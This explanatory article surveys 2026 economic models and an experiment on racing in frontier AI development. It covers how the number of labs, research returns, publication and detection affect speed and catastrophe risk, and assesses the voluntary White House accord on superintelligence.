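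How firms divide their resources determines the direction of this result, but the gain in speed is smaller when λ is lower. Suppose that having more firms raises the share of resources spent on speed from 40 to 60 percent. The pace of research rises by 50 percent if λ is 1 but by only 22 percent if λ is 0.5, although firms take the same amount of resources from safety in both cases.

### How much faster a race goes

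*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes λ directly and quantifies the effect of racing. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Computing power doubles every six months, and λ is 0.5. Gan also assumes a strong feedback loop, in which improvements in AI make research ten times as productive over the period. The estimates of r leave it uncertain whether the feedback is that strong.

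At full speed, a laboratory spends half of its computing power on this research and takes 18 months. Halving that share to 25 percent delays the end only to 22.1 months. One reason is that half the computing power still gives 71 percent of the pace when λ is 0.5. The other is that a slower laboratory reaches the later stages with more computing power. Gan's formula for the finishing date can separate the two reasons:

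| | Computing power doubles every six months | Computing power stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 22.1 months | 25.5 months |
| λ = 1 | 23.4 months | 36 months |

The growth of computing power matters more than concavity here. While computing power grows this fast, the delay is short for either value of λ. If it stopped growing, the delay would differ by almost a year between the two values.

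In the model, both having powerful AI and training more powerful AI are dangerous. Safety research continues throughout and reduces both dangers, so a slower takeoff leaves more time for it. A year of safety research cuts the later danger at any given capability level by almost two thirds. A catastrophe destroys the future profits of every laboratory, including those that were careful.

Laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. First, arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, though nobody's chance would change if everyone arrived earlier together. Second, a laboratory that speeds up increases the danger it shares with all its rivals but counts only its own expected loss.

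Gan expresses both as a hurdle, the smallest cut in cumulative hazard that makes a laboratory accept one more month of delay:

hurdle = N × d + (N − 1) × κ × p

Here N is the number of laboratories, d is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, d = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and p = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, of which the contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points. Under a common rule, the hurdle falls to d, or 0.25 percent, because the laboratories count the danger to all of them and no longer gain from beating one another.

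| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each also counts the danger to its rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from Gan's formula. Removing either cause slows the race a great deal. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first and 39 percent if removed second, an average of 65 percent.

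These numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that it is that strong.

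Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8 percent and takes about 48 months by the same formula. The contest's average share of the difference falls to 44 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model no longer fits the assumed race, because laboratories would go faster without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

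Neither cause of racing depends on λ, but the length of the delay does. The 69-month figure also depends on computing power continuing to double every six months until it is about 2,900 times as large, which is why 0.06 percent of it is enough to finish. Waiting also helps only if laboratories learn more about safety over time. Otherwise, delay would prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

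Gan's results on the number of competitors agree with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although in Gan's model each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The race takes about 28 months with two laboratories and under 15 months with four, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 81 percent.

### What instant publication would change

In the same model, laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish every capability finding immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them, so each weighs the full added danger against the benefit of finishing sooner. Spillovers discourage research much as they do in ordinary industries, but here slower research makes everyone safer.

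In practice, publication is much less complete. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on a general index. With Gan's value of κ, a four-month head start would still raise a laboratory's odds against a rival by 35 percent. Laboratories also keep much of their research private, and foreign competitors can use whatever they publish. The model includes only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, not the harm that other people could do with published methods.

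### When competitors can pace themselves

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses its research share once, so it cannot respond when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate, and AI can advance faster. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety does.

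Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 40 percent a year, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The annual risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. There are three possibilities:

- If the risk is below 10 percent a year, both firms race. Racing together raises their profits by 20 percent a year and pacing together by 10 percent, so the extra growth outweighs the risk.
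- If the risk is between 10 and 30 percent, they may both race or both pace. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
- If the risk is above 30 percent, racing regardless of what the other does is no longer stable. A firm would slow down even against a rival that always raced, because the safer period would be worth more than the lost growth.

In the middle range, pacing lasts only if each firm expects the other to start racing as soon as it notices a breach. This threat is weaker when a firm can build a better model in secret and reveal it only at release, because the firm gains a lead before its rival responds. In this example, with a discount rate of 24 percent and a disaster risk of 12 percent a year, pacing breaks down if models stay hidden for more than about eight months. With a risk of 20 percent, pacing lasts even when models stay hidden for almost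 four years.

Research in this model has no cost, and a racing firm always advances at the same speed, so there are no diminishing returns and no feedback loop. The conclusion depends, however, on how fast AI can advance compared with safety. If AI progress accelerated until safety was a quarter as fast, the two thresholds would rise from 10 and 30 percent to 15 and 45 percent, which would make racing more likely. But the risk would probably also rise as AI got further ahead of safety, so the overall effect is unclear.

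In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that only further development is risky and that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the risk. If they learn this too slowly, they may race until a disaster happens, and they certainly will if each has too little trust that the other will ever stop.

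Faster detection does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can encourage each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. When detection is instant, neither λ nor r affects where firms stop, since firms can only advance at a fixed speed or stop. Faster research would bring them to the same point sooner, but with slow detection it would carry them further past that point before they noticed that a rival had stopped.

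### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave like the competitors in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play rival developers. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

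Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose the unsafe option half the time faced a 30 percent risk. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models, a player who had a setback lost everything earned in the race.

Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. An unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 percent.

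The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers had not planned these tests, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

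If the experiment's result holds up, it would count against the patent-race models in which a follower gives up, and would fit the prediction of Emery-Xu and colleagues that weaker competitors take more risks. But in the experiment, a risk endangered only the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. Unsafe choices also always increased speed by 50 percent, so the experiment cannot show how behaviour changes with λ.

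### The pacing proposals and the White House accord

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to make it possible to pace development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

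On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. Audits could make laboratories do more safety research, but the benefit is limited if they keep racing. If every laboratory raised safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent while racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule, it would be 4 percent.

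The models differ on whether voluntary limits on speed can work. In Gan's model, laboratories would not keep a pledge to slow down. If one of three kept it anyway, its rivals would reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall about a quarter as much as under a common rule. UChicago Harris reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, rivals slow down when one company makes a credible commitment. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can limit their own speed without government help if the danger is large enough and each soon notices when the other speeds up.

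Much therefore depends on whether companies can see one another's unreleased models and research spending. The accord does not require them to publish audit results, so it may do little to help them see these. A binding rule on speed would not rely on trust but could conflict with competition law. Even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.
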